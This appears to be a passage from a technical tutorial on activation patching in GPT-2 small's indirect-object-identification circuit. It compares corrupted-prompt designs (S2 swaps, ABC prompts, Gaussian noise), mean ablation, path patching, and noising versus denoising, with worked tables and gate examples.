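These four heads seem to account for nearly the whole answer with the S2-swapped prompt and a quarter of it with the identity-only prompt. The heads do the same job in both cases, but their stronger signal, position, is the same in the clean and identity-only runs, so the patch leaves it unchanged. Zhang and Nanda patched in the opposite direction, restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads in S2-swapped runs, and measured a recovery score of 1.04, close to the 0.95 in the first row.

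The identity-only prompt should also change the residual stream map. In S2-swapped runs, restoring the stream at END at the start of layer 9 recovers almost the full clean score. In identity-only runs, the restored information is still mainly "avoid the first name", which rules out "Mary" in "Mary and John ... Mary". By symmetry with the 1.77 above, the logit difference should be about −1.77 and the recovery score about 0.25. These predictions come from the patching results, and a student can check them with the sweep from the first exercise.

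It is less certain what the place signal encodes. Wang and colleagues lengthened the start of the source sentences while keeping the distance between S1 and S2 constant. Patching from these sentences only changed the logit difference from 3.56 to 3.57, so the absolute position of S1 doesn't seem to matter. They expect that the signal mostly encodes the distance between S1 and S2. Their test doesn't rule out a signal for order (first or second), because lengthening the start of the sentence also preserves order.

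The place signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* describes the duplicate-token heads as also passing on the subject's name. But in the IOI paper, changing the name in the outputs of both types of head had little effect, so the S-inhibition heads probably get the identity signal mostly from another source. The simplest candidate is the representation of the word itself at S2.

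Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment on their own IOI sentences and asked whether different heads carry the two signals. They scored each assignment of heads to signals by how closely a simple model of the two signals predicted the logit difference after a patch. The best assignment of whole heads assigned the place signal to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and the identity signal to head 8.10. Its mean squared error was 2.45 for the place and 2.82 for the identity, or typical errors of about 1.6 and 1.7 in the logit difference.

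The errors fell to 2.20 and 2.08 when the researchers used a trained method to find directions within the heads' outputs for each signal. This suggests that individual heads carry some of both signals. The errors are still large compared with an average logit difference of about 3.5, although some of the error may be variation between sentences. If the assignment of heads is roughly right, switching from S2-swapped to identity-only prompts should reduce the scores of heads 7.9 and 8.6 more than the score of head 8.10.

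*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) applies the same approach to multiple-choice questions, with two kinds of corrupted prompt, one that changes the symbol of the correct option and one that changes its content. In multiple choice, unlike IOI, researchers can change two variables in the same prompt and still distinguish their effects. Mueller and colleagues change both the position of the right answer and the letters of the options. Patching a component that carries the position should make the model give the original prompt's letter at the new position, while patching one that carries the answer letter should produce the letter from the other prompt. IOI has only two names, so reversing either signal favours the same wrong answer.

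### Swapping S2 and replacing S1 and IO

Zhang and Nanda ran their sweep of single heads with two corruptions, scoring both by logit difference. The first was the S2 swap. In the second, they replaced S1 and the indirect object with random names and left S2 unchanged. Only three heads appear in both lists of detected heads.

| Corruption | Example | Positive effect | Negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
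| S2 swapped | "John and Mary ... Mary" | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| S1 and IO replaced | "Alice and Bob ... John" | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |

In the first list, information about the repeated name passes from S2 to the output through induction head 5.5, three S-inhibition heads, and then name mover 9.9 and the two negative name movers. All of these heads' outputs differ between the two runs, and the corrupted sentence still contains both "John" and "Mary", so restoring one head's output can change the model's choice between them.

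The other two name movers, 9.6 and 10.0, also depend on the S-inhibition heads, so their absence from the first list doesn't mean they have no effect. Each S-inhibition head can influence all three name movers, while patching a name mover restores only its own output. The detection threshold also depends on the spread of effects across all heads, so a few very large effects raise it and can leave heads with moderate effects below it.

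The second list contains all three name movers and both negative name movers, but no S-inhibition heads or earlier heads. "Mary" doesn't appear in "Alice and Bob ... John". Patching in a name mover's clean output adds "Mary" directly to the prediction, which raises the logit difference. The negative name movers' clean outputs lower it.

An S-inhibition head's clean output contains no such answer, only information about which name or position to avoid. Restoring it in the corrupted run can make the name movers attend to "Bob" rather than "Alice", but the logit difference compares "Mary" with "John". The score therefore barely changes, even though the head's activations are quite different in the two runs. The same applies to the induction and duplicate-token heads. For a patch to change the score, the activations must differ between the runs, and the rest of the patched run must contain whatever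 the restored signal acts on.

Zhang and Nanda suggest that the S2 swap traces the indirect object's value or position, while replacing S1 and IO at fixed positions shows where the model processes the values of those names. This explains why the name movers stand out in the second list. But the second corruption also removes the repetition. "John" now appears only once, so the model has no repeated name to avoid.

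Heimersheim and Nanda's table includes "Alice and Bob ... Alice", a cleaner way to change the names because it keeps the repetition in the same place. Based on the circuit, the sweep would probably still find mainly name movers and negative name movers, since the sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John". Patching the heads' values and attention patterns separately should show how the two corruptions differ.

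The table uses the same made-up late head, with clean attention weights of 0.6 on position 4 and 0.1 on position 2. Each unit of attention to "Mary" adds 4 to the logit difference, each unit to "John" subtracts 4, and attention to "Alice" or "Bob" has no effect. The table leaves out attention to S2 and holds the other heads fixed.

| Corrupted prompt | Weights on positions 4 / 2 in the corrupted run | Output patch | Value patch | Pattern patch |
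|---|---|---|---|---|
| "John and Mary ... Mary" | 0.1 / 0.6 | +4.0 | 0 | +4.0 |
| "Alice and Bob ... Alice" | 0.6 / 0.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 | 0 |
| "Alice and Bob ... John" | 0.35 / 0.35 | +2.0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the head's attention changes in the first row, and only the names it reads change in the second. Both change in the third row, where restoring either one alone recovers none of the logit difference. With clean values but equal attention, the head copies "Mary" and "John" equally. With clean attention but corrupted values, it copies mostly "Bob". Someone who restored the values and attention separately after replacing S1 and IO might conclude that neither matters, although the head's whole output adds 2 to the logit difference.

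Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several choices of corrupted tokens when a prompt has more than one important word. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with small changes because they make it easier to work out what each component tracks. For IOI, this favours using the prompts from the two-by-two table in the first sweeps and replacing the names in a separate test of the heads that write the answer.

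### Recent evidence on prompts and circuits

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's 144 heads by how much the logit difference fell when they patched corrupted activations into the clean run. Induction head 5.5 came second with ABC prompts, but none of the four induction heads was in the top 26 with name-swapped prompts. The name-swap result seems to contradict the first list above, in which 5.5 stands out after an S2 swap.

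The conflict more likely comes from which words the two papers swapped than from the direction of the patch. With swapped names, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the two directions ranked the heads in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.919. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* describes a corruption "where the name tokens are swapped". If this means exchanging John and Mary throughout, the corrupted prompt is "Mary and John ... Mary", and the repeated name stays in the same position. Induction heads mainly pass on that position, so patching them should have little effect. If the researchers swapped only S2, the two papers do disagree about head 5.5. "Swapped names" is too vague to describe a patching experiment, and printing one full example of the corrupted prompt avoids the problem.

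Name order may also affect which components the model uses. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt that GPT-2 small answered correctly. The circuits formed two clean clusters, one for prompts that mention the subject first and one for prompts that mention the indirect object first. Within each cluster, the circuits did not group clearly by template wording.

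The clean prompt belongs to the first cluster, along with "Mary and John ... Mary". The S2-swapped prompt belongs to the second, because John is now the indirect object and comes first. The standard S2 swap so compares runs from different clusters, and an average over both name orders may combine two somewhat different sets of heads. Plotting the two orders separately would show whether this affects a given result. Wu and colleagues run circuit discovery separately for each template, because they found that different templates activate distinct circuits.

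The S2 swap and the replacement of S1 and IO give different lists of heads, but the lists fit together as parts of one circuit, so they don't necessarily mean that the model has two mechanisms. Makou and colleagues found a more extreme case in a copying task, where they extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models while varying how common the words in the prompt were. The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

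They didn't vary the corrupted prompt in this way, but their test would suit that question too. A student can take the heads found with one corruption and measure how well they account for the model's behaviour under another. The metric, the patching method and the selection rule should stay the same in both sweeps, because a change of method alone can produce almost entirely different circuits. On IOI, Méloux and colleagues compared circuits from two variants of a gradient-based method in a Llama model and found a Jaccard similarity of 0.071, so the circuits shared about 7% of the connections found in either.

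## Corrupted prompts that remove the repetition: unrelated names and random noise

Every prompt in the two-by-two table repeats a name, so patching between two of them can't reveal a component that only detects repetition, regardless of which name is repeated. Finding such a component requires a corrupted prompt without a repeated name. Researchers usually make one by putting unrelated names in all three slots or by adding random numbers to the embedding of S2.

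### What an ABC prompt keeps and what it removes

The ABC version of the shops sentence is "When Alice and Bob went to the shops, Charlie gave the bag to". If the new names are single tokens, every word keeps its position. The sentence has the same grammar and still needs a recipient, but it contains neither "John" nor "Mary". It also has no single right answer, because Charlie could be giving the bag to Alice or Bob.

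The student still subtracts John's logit from Mary's. The name movers have neither name to copy and the S-inhibition heads have neither to exclude, leaving only the model's general preference between the two tokens. That preference includes the constant that favours "John" by about 1. If nothing else favoured either name, the corrupted logit difference would be about −1 when "Mary" is the answer and about +1 when "John" is. If both prompts in such a pair use the same ABC sentence, their average is exactly 0, because swapping the answer tokens only flips the sign.

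The corrupted logit difference on a single prompt can be some way from 0, however. With corrupted baselines of −1 and 1, the two shops prompts have denominators of 3.337 + 1 = 4.34 and 3.202 − 1 = 2.20. A patch that adds 1 to the logit difference then scores 0.23 on the first prompt and 0.45 on the second. Averaging the logit differences over both prompts before dividing removes this discrepancy.

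If the student draws three different replacement names from a list of 100 without excluding the two in the clean prompt, about 6% of the ABC sentences will contain "John" or "Mary" by chance. Excluding them takes one line of code.

In the layer 0 row of the residual stream map, patching a position has the same effect as restoring the original word there. Restoring S1 gives "John and Bob ... Charlie", restoring IO gives "Alice and Mary ... Charlie", and restoring S2 gives "Alice and Bob ... John". None of these prompts repeats a name. The IO cell may still have a positive score because the model can now copy "Mary" from the sentence, but it would do so without using repetition to rule out another name. The score reaches 1 only when the student restores all three names.

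Heimersheim and Nanda also list a milder corruption, "John and Mary ... Alice", which removes the repetition but keeps both candidates. The prompt no longer favors either name, so the baseline logit difference should again be near 0. Because "John" is still in the prompt, a restored signal to avoid that name can have an effect, which it wouldn't in an ABC sentence made of unrelated names.

### One ABC prompt or the mean of many

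Wang and colleagues used ABC prompts mainly to switch heads off through mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. Averaging removes information that varies across the set, such as which name a head is copying, but keeps what is constant, such as the fact that it is copying a name. Setting the output to zero is simpler, but it gave noisy results in their experiments, and later layers may depend on the head's average output as a constant.

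The reference set therefore has to vary everything that the experimenter wants to remove. Averaging over ordinary IOI sentences would preserve the signal that a name has been repeated, because all of them repeat one. ABC sentences never contain that signal. Wang and colleagues took a separate average for each template, since position 10 might hold a name in one template and a verb in another.

Patching from a single ABC prompt would replace the original names with that prompt's own. Suppose a name mover's output is c + n, where c is the same for every sentence in a template and n depends on the names. Copying the output from one ABC run inserts the n for its names, such as Alice, Bob and Charlie. The logit difference doesn't include Alice's logit, but later heads read the inserted name and may respond to it. Averaging the output over k independent ABC prompts shrinks the spread of n by a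 factor of √k, to 38% of its original size with 7 prompts and 10% with 100.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much this matters for the 26-head circuit. The original test, in which the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, used averages over about seven ABC prompts per template. The percentage rose steadily as Miller and colleagues enlarged the ABC set. It was lower when they replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its value from a single ABC prompt instead of the average over 100. The 87% therefore partly reflects the size of the ABC set, and papers that report such a figure should state that size.

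Students can easily end up with too few prompts per template for a useful average. The exercise code *attribution path patch* builds its ABC set from 25 IOI prompts, using the instruction "ABB->XYZ, BAB->XYZ" to replace the names in both name orders. If the prompts come from the paper's 15 templates, that is fewer than two per template.

For some purposes, a single matched ABC prompt is a better source of replacement values than an ABC mean, because it can disturb the model less. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson replaced one head or MLP at a time on IOI and measured how far the model's output distribution moved. For comparison, they trained the constant replacement for each component that moved the distribution least. For the median component, this minimum shift was 89% of the shift from a matched ABC prompt but only 32% of the shift from an ABC mean.

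The two results are compatible. An ABC prompt made from the clean sentence keeps that sentence's place, object and template, which improves its score on a measure of the whole output distribution. Li and Janson's formula also averages over the whole task, while Wang and colleagues averaged within a template. The case for the mean is strongest when the student replaces many heads at once, averages within templates and scores only the choice between the two names.

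### Matched ABC prompts in path patching

Path patching in the IOI paper uses the ABC distribution differently. Wang and colleagues paired each IOI sentence with one ABC sentence and averaged the results over more than 200 pairs, so the averaging came after the runs instead of before them. To test whether a head h affects the queries of the name movers directly, they

1. ran both sentences and cached the activations;
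2. ran the IOI sentence again with h set to its ABC value and every other head frozen at its clean value, and saved the queries that the name movers would have computed;
3. ran the IOI sentence a last time with only those queries replaced, letting everything after them respond.

A large fall in the logit difference means h matters through that route. ABC prompts suit this search because they remove all the information the task needs.

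### Broad prompts for testing, narrow ones for exploring

The same property makes the ABC prompt a good test of a finished circuit. Suppose someone proposes a circuit that omits the previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, and tests it by corrupting every head outside it. With S2-swapped prompts, corrupting those two heads just after S1 changes nothing, so the test can't reveal the omission. ABC prompts put a different name at S1, which changes what the two heads write, so the logit difference can fall.

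This breadth is a drawback for exploration. If a head stands out with ABC prompts, it might be tracking the identity of the repeated name, the place of its first mention, the fact of repetition or simply the names themselves. A narrow change, such as the identity-only swap, leaves fewer explanations. To confirm a proposed circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a wide set of prompts that changes every variable in it. They add that narrow prompts make it easier for a patch on one component to restore the answer, because they corrupt less of the run.

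Even the ABC distribution holds some things constant. In every ABC sentence, the model should predict a name at END, so a circuit can pass the test without the components that cause it to predict a name. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for including those components in the circuit, and mean ablation for taking the need for a name as given. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zeroing that connection breaks the program, but replacing its value with one from another input has no effect, so the correct circuit depends on the kind of replacement.

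A harsher replacement can also lower the same circuit's score. Variengien, a co-author of the IOI paper, replaced the values on every path outside the circuit with values from a sentence that had the same template but a random subject and indirect object. The logit difference averaged 1.854, half of the original, with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points. The test made two changes, replacing values along separate paths and taking them from individual sentences, so it doesn't show which one lowered the score from 87%.

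### Noise on the embedding of S2

Unlike both kinds of name replacement, Gaussian noise doesn't need a second sentence that lines up with the first. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. They added random numbers to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, then restored clean activations to see which ones brought the fact back. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%.

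For IOI, Zhang and Nanda added the noise at S2:

x′ = x + ε, with each ε_i drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3σ

Here x is the starting vector at S2 and σ is the standard deviation of the token embeddings. Meng and colleagues write N(0; ν) with ν = 3σ, which looks like a variance, but Li and Janson write the covariance as 9Σ, which shows that 3σ is the standard deviation. Because one random draw can be unusual, Meng and colleagues repeated the process ten times for each text.

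Noise appeals most when a prompt has no natural counterpart. Li and Janson point out that someone has to invent matched prompts for each new task, and that this may be impossible for some tasks. Zhang and Nanda keep noise as a fallback for prompts whose words have no equivalent of the same token length. Noise doesn't supply a wrong answer, though, so a student who wants a logit difference still has to choose one. Zhang and Nanda computed theirs with the same two names as in the S2 swap.

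Noise at 3σ makes the name hard for the model to use but doesn't fully delete it. The noise has nine times the variance of the embedding, so the noisy vector has a correlation of about 1/√10, or 0.32, with the original. Two unrelated vectors with 768 entries typically have a correlation of about 0.04 in either direction, so if embeddings spread evenly over those dimensions, the noisy vector still resembles " John" far more than an unrelated vector would.

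This fits Meng and colleagues' finding that noise at 1σ had too little effect for their method to work. Uniform noise between −3σ and 3σ, which has a standard deviation of only 1.7σ, also had smaller effects than the Gaussian version. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model can recover the right answer when the noise is only slightly below the usual level. They give ineffective corruption as a main reason few researchers still used the method by 2024.

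### Does noise do more than remove information?

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also disturbs the model, because it produces inputs unlike anything in training. They found that, on 500 clean prompts, the name movers at END put an average of 0.58 of their attention on IO. Swapping S2 kept this pattern but exchanged the roles of the two names. Adding noise to S2 split the attention between the names, with 0.26 on IO and 0.21 on S1.

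The split is weaker evidence than it looks. Noise obscures the repeated name but leaves "John and Mary" in the opening clause, so the name movers no longer receive a clear signal about which name to avoid. "John and Mary ... Alice", an ordinary sentence, should have the same effect. Wang and colleagues also saw attention move from IO to S1 without adding noise, when they replaced the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers with ABC activations. The S2 swap is a poor control because it replaces the signal with its opposite. Comparing the noisy prompt with "John and Mary ... Alice" would separate the effect of losing information about the repeated name from the disturbance caused by the noise.

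The restoration experiment is harder to explain away. Restoring the clean values of the S-inhibition heads gave a recovery score of 1.04 in S2-swapped runs but only 0.49 in noisy ones, and it returned the name movers' attention to nearly normal only in the swapped runs. Zhang and Nanda speculate that in noisy runs, other corrupted information still reaches the name movers.

If "values" means only the value vectors, the S-inhibition heads may collect less of the restored signal because they attend less to S2 without a clear repetition. They have to attend to S2 to pick up the restored values, and Wang and colleagues found that heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which respond to the repetition, affect the S-inhibition heads' keys. If Zhang and Nanda restored the heads' complete outputs, this more mundane explanation fails and theirs gains support.

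The clearest anomaly is head 0.10, a duplicate-token head that helps with clean sentences. In noisy runs, restoring its clean output appeared to make the model worse. The head is in layer 0, so it reads the noisy embedding directly, and its attention from S2 to S1 largely disappears. However, its effect passed the detection threshold only when Zhang and Nanda measured probability or KL divergence. Its effect on logit difference was negative but below the threshold, so some of the apparent harm may be to the probability of names in general rather than to the choice between them.

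Apart from that reversed sign, every head that noise revealed belongs to the IOI circuit. With logit difference as the metric, noise on S2 revealed the same seven heads as the S2 swap, plus the duplicate-token head 3.0. Noise on S1 and IO revealed all three name movers with every metric, but replacing those names revealed only head 9.9 when the metric was probability.

Results on other tasks are mixed. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise made the peak in the middle MLP layers two to five times as high as word replacement did. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacement gave peaks up to four times sharper. On the greater-than task, Zhang and Nanda describe the heads found by the two methods as mostly disjoint, but their table shows more overlap than that suggests. By logit difference, the lists share three of their five helpful heads, though the noise list also includes three harmful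 heads that the replacement list doesn't.

Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and ask for closer tests. They warn that noise could conceivably make results unreliable or even illusory, but they do not claim that results from noise are illusory or inflated. They studied models of up to 6 billion parameters and only patched clean activations into corrupted runs.

Later work mostly supports their preference for replacing words, without settling the reason for it. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) switched to word replacement on the grounds that a patch into a noisy run may score well because it makes an abnormal input less abnormal, rather than because the patched state matters for the answer. Li and Janson made a more direct comparison on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with a trained constant instead of adding noise. With the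 constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while no group of five layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 averaged 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

Noise thus seems to give many unimportant layers a small positive score. Li and Janson trained the constant to make each restoration work as well as possible. This would favour high peaks, but it can't easily explain why the other layers scored lower. They tested the constant on prompts they hadn't used for training. None of these studies includes the same comparison on IOI.

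### Matching the corrupted prompt to the question

Matched names are easy to find for IOI, so noise is useful for little beyond practice with the method. The table lists a suitable corruption for each question, with "John and Mary ... John" as the clean prompt.

| Question | Corrupted prompt | Corrupted logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Which components carry the information about the repeated name, of either kind? | "John and Mary ... Mary" (S2-swapped) | Opposite of clean |
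| Which of them carry its identity? | "Mary and John ... Mary" | Opposite of clean |
| Which of them carry its place? | "Mary and John ... John" | Same sign as clean, so report raw changes or attention |
| Which components respond to there being a repetition at all? | "John and Mary ... Alice" | Near 0 |
| Which components carry the names to the output? | "Alice and Bob ... Alice" | Near 0 |
| Which heads affect a chosen later component directly? | One matched ABC prompt per sentence, with path patching | Near 0 on average |
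| Does a proposed circuit work without the other heads? | Mean over many ABC prompts from the same template | Near 0 on average |
| Where should a search start if no matched prompt exists? | Gaussian noise on the key word, with several draws and a check that the answer really suffers | Depends on the noise level |

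## Restoring the answer or breaking it: the two directions of a patch

Both sweeps in this exercise use denoising, which copies clean activations into a corrupted run. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, denoising tests whether an activation is enough to restore the answer, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain the answer. Neither result implies the other, because a necessary component may not be able to restore the answer alone, and a component that can restore it may be unnecessary if another one does the same job.

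"How to use and interpret activation patching" illustrates the difference between the two directions with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising, which patches corrupted activations into the clean run, breaks the answer at either word's embedding, at the head or at the neuron. Denoising, which patches clean activations into the corrupted run, restores the answer only at the neuron. Restoring only the head gives the neuron "Nobel" but leaves a random word in place of "Peace".

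Denoising the neuron works even though the head's output is still corrupted in that run, because the neuron's clean output already reflects a clean head. A successful denoising patch therefore only needs to cover a cross-section of the circuit. In the Nobel example, restoring two connections is enough, but a noising test that corrupts everything else has to leave three connections clean. Likewise, in IOI, patching END at the start of layer 9 restores almost the full score without changing anything at S2.

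### AND and OR gates in zeros and ones

Heimersheim and Nanda reduce the problem to two components, A and B, that feed a third, C. Only C connects to the output. In the table, 1 is a component's clean value and 0 its corrupted value. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one is.

| Run | A | B | C in an AND gate | C in an OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
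| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noising A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noising B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Noising C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Denoising succeeds when C ends up as 1, and noising has an effect when C ends up as 0. In the AND gate, noising finds all three components and denoising finds only C. In the OR gate, denoising finds all three and noising finds only C.

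In the published description of the OR gate, the bullet point on noising mistakenly says "only denoising C restores the output" and "Denoising found only one of the circuit components". It should say that only noising C breaks the output and that noising found only one component. The published conclusion that denoising works better for an OR gate is correct.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third type, the ADDER gate, whose inputs each contribute a share. If C is the average of A and B, patching A alone sets C to 0.5 in either direction, so both directions find A. This suggests that components only noising finds belong to AND gates, those only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those both find belong to ADDER gates. The two searches have to be equally strict, because if one has a more lenient threshold, some ADDER components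 will appear in only one list and look like parts of an AND or OR gate.

Gradient estimates, such as attribution patching, are less reliable on these gates than exact patches. An AND gate's output is C = A × B, so its slope with respect to A is B. B is 0 in the corrupted run, where a denoising estimate starts, so the estimate for A is 0. An OR gate's output is A + B − A × B, so its slope with respect to A is 1 − B, which is 0 in the clean run, where a noising estimate starts. Chen and colleagues conclude that gradient methods miss every input to an OR gate when noising and every input to an AND gate when denoising. A greedy search does better because it leaves each corrupted component corrupted as it proceeds. Once it has corrupted A in an OR gate, the answer depends on B, so the search keeps B.

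### Why both directions give the same map on the notebook's prompts

The TransformerLens notebook makes its corrupted set by swapping the two prompts in each pair. In the shops pair, prompt X contains "John gave" and has the answer "Mary", while prompt Y contains "Mary gave" and has the answer "John".

To denoise X, the student runs the model on Y and copies in an activation from X. To noise Y, the student runs the model on Y, which is now the clean prompt, and copies in an activation from its corrupted prompt, which is X. These are the same run. Only the labels on the answers differ, since the logit difference for X is logit(Mary) − logit(John) and the one for Y is logit(John) − logit(Mary). Therefore

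noising result for Y = −(denoising result for X)

and the same holds with X and Y exchanged. The patched values below are made up, but the baselines are the notebook's 3.337 and 3.202.

| Patched run | logit(Mary) − logit(John) | Read as denoising | Read as noising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y, with an activation from X | −1.2 | X: −1.2, recovery score 0.31 | Y: 1.2, noising score 0.31 |
| X, with an activation from Y | 0.6 | Y: −0.6, recovery score 0.42 | X: 0.6, noising score 0.42 |

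The mean logit difference is −0.9 for denoising and 0.9 for noising, and the mean score is 0.36 for both. In general, let c be the average clean logit difference, so that the corrupted average is −c, and let D and N be the average patched logit differences for denoising and noising. Since N = −D,

noising score = (c − N) / 2c = (c + D) / 2c = recovery score

The share of the answer that noising destroys equals the share that denoising restores, so the two averaged heat maps are the same. This follows from the set-up, so it holds for a single head, a whole layer or any group of components, however later layers respond to the patch. Running both sweeps on these eight prompts doubles the compute and adds only a check that the code is consistent.

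The result holds only if every corrupted prompt also appears in the set as a clean prompt, with the same partner and weight. The student must also patch the same activations in both directions and average over both members of each pair. On the X prompt alone, the made-up patch scores 0.31 when denoising and 0.42 when noising. If the student plots the two name orders separately, the noising map for one order will match the denoising map for the other.

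Exchanging the two names must also change only the sign of the metric. Probability doesn't meet this condition. On S2-swapped prompts, the probability of the right name starts at about 3% in a denoising run and 48% in a noising run, so the two maps can look quite different. Noising avoids the floor that hid head 11.10, because corrupting a negative name mover should raise the probability, which has plenty of room to rise from 48%. The noising metric must also measure the loss from the clean baseline, since the recovery formula would give 1 minus each value.

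Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising and left the comparison with noising to future work. In their S2-swapped prompts, swapping S2 again restores the original sentence, and the corrupted sentences come from the same distribution as the clean ones. With the logit difference and a large random sample, noising should therefore produce nearly the same average effects as denoising, differing only by sampling error, and largely the same list of heads.

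Two comparisons from earlier sections fit this. The S-inhibition heads scored nearly the same when Wang and colleagues corrupted them as when Zhang and Nanda restored them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads in nearly the same order whether they corrupted or restored them. Their two rankings differ slightly, probably because most of the 144 heads have effects near 0, so sampling error can easily change their order.

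Because of the symmetry, the averaged map can't be used to distinguish an AND gate from an OR gate. Suppose 1 now stands for favouring "Mary" and 0 for favouring "John", and C favours "Mary" only if both A and B do.

| Clean prompt | A and B, clean | A and B, corrupted | Denoising A | Noising A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (answer "Mary") | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | C = 0, not restored | C = 0, broken |
| Y (answer "John") | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | C = 0, restored | C = 0, still right |

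The same mechanism behaves as an AND gate for X and as an OR gate for Y. Patching A in either direction succeeds on only one of the two prompts, so its score averages 0.5 in both directions, as it would in an ADDER gate. Sorting components by direction, as Chen and colleagues propose, would therefore class every component on this set as ADDER. The difference is still visible in the separate denoising scores, which are 0 for X and 1 for Y.

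### ABC prompts in both directions

With ABC prompts, the two directions are no longer symmetric, because "Alice and Bob ... Charlie" is never a clean prompt with an answer of its own. Denoising patches activations into a run on a sentence with no repeated name, while noising patches them into a run on an ordinary IOI sentence, so the two directions no longer share any patched runs.

In *how to think about activation patching*, Nanda recommends such a prompt to see how the directions differ, since the corrupted run then "doesn't need IOI at all". His example is "John and Mary ... Charlie", which he also calls an ABC prompt although it keeps both candidate names.

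In the clean run, the made-up name mover from the earlier sections attends mostly to "Mary" and contributes 2 to the logit difference. In the ABC run, where the prompt has three unrelated names, it splits its attention equally between "Alice" and "Bob" and contributes 0. The table's values are based on the assumptions that this head is the only source of the logit difference and that the S-inhibition heads fully control its attention.

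| What the student patches | Denoising in the ABC run | Recovery score | Noising in the clean run | Noising score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition outputs | 0.6 on "Bob", 0.1 on "Alice" | 0 | 0.35 each on "Mary" and "John" | 1 |
| First two names, as the name mover reads them | 0.35 each on "Mary" and "John" | 0 | 0.6 on "Bob", 0.1 on "Alice" | 1 |
| Both of the above | 0.6 on "Mary", 0.1 on "John" | 1 | 0.35 each on "Alice" and "Bob" | 1 |
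| Name mover's output | Contributes 2 | 1 | Contributes 0 | 1 |

Restoring the S-inhibition outputs in the corrupted run only shifts the name mover's attention between Alice and Bob, as it does when S1 and IO are replaced. Corrupting the same outputs in the clean run removes the name mover's preference for "Mary", so the model no longer answers correctly. Patching the name mover's own output has a large effect in both directions because that output already contains the chosen name.

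Nanda describes the name mover's attention as a Boolean AND. The query must encode which name is repeated, and the keys must encode where the names are. An S2-swapped prompt leaves the first two names in place, so restoring the query is enough to recover the answer. An ABC prompt corrupts both inputs, so restoring only one of them fails. Chen and colleagues found that AND gates often join different functions that a task needs. Finding the repeated name and storing the candidates are a good example of two such functions.

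If Nanda's argument is right, restoring both inputs should also work. A student can test this by patching in the clean residual stream at S1 and IO before layer 0, together with the clean outputs of the four S-inhibition heads at END. Patching in only the names is equivalent to running the prompt "John and Mary ... Charlie", which gives a logit difference near 0. Also patching in the S-inhibition outputs should recover most of the clean score.

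In Zhang and Nanda's appendix, the denoising maps for ABC prompts show the negative name movers only when the metric is the logit difference, not probability. The remark beside the maps that there is "no negative head in the plot" must therefore refer to the probability map. Zhang and Nanda name the positive heads only for their other corruptions. The one closest to ABC replaces S1 and IO, and the heads listed for it include name movers but no S-inhibition heads, as the AND gate predicts.

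The main evidence for noising with ABC prompts comes from Wang and colleagues' path patching. Corrupting a head's direct route to the logits greatly reduced the logit difference for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and greatly increased it for 10.7 and 11.10. Corrupting heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 only along their routes to the name movers' queries also reduced it significantly. An ordinary noising patch would let each head's corrupted output spread along every route, so its effect could be larger or smaller. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used ordinary patches, and induction head 5.5 ranked high in their results.

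| Statement about ABC prompts | Basis |
|---|---|
| Corrupting name movers in the clean run lowers the logit difference | Measured for their direct effect |
| Corrupting S-inhibition heads in the clean run lowers it | Measured for the route through the name movers' queries |
| Corrupting induction head 5.5 in the clean run lowers it | Measured with ordinary patches |
| Restoring negative name movers in the ABC run lowers it | Measured with ordinary patches |
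| Restoring a name mover in the ABC run raises it | Argued here, and measured when only S1 and IO change |
| Restoring an S-inhibition head in the ABC run hardly moves it | Argued here, with no detection when only S1 and IO change |
| Restoring the S-inhibition heads and the first two names together recovers most of it | Argued, not measured |

A noising map made with ABC prompts should therefore show more of the circuit than a denoising map made from the same prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda say that noising is typically too sensitive and denoising not sensitive enough, and they recommend narrow changes to the prompt to bring the two closer together. The notebook's exchanged pairs are the extreme case, in which noising and denoising give identical averages.

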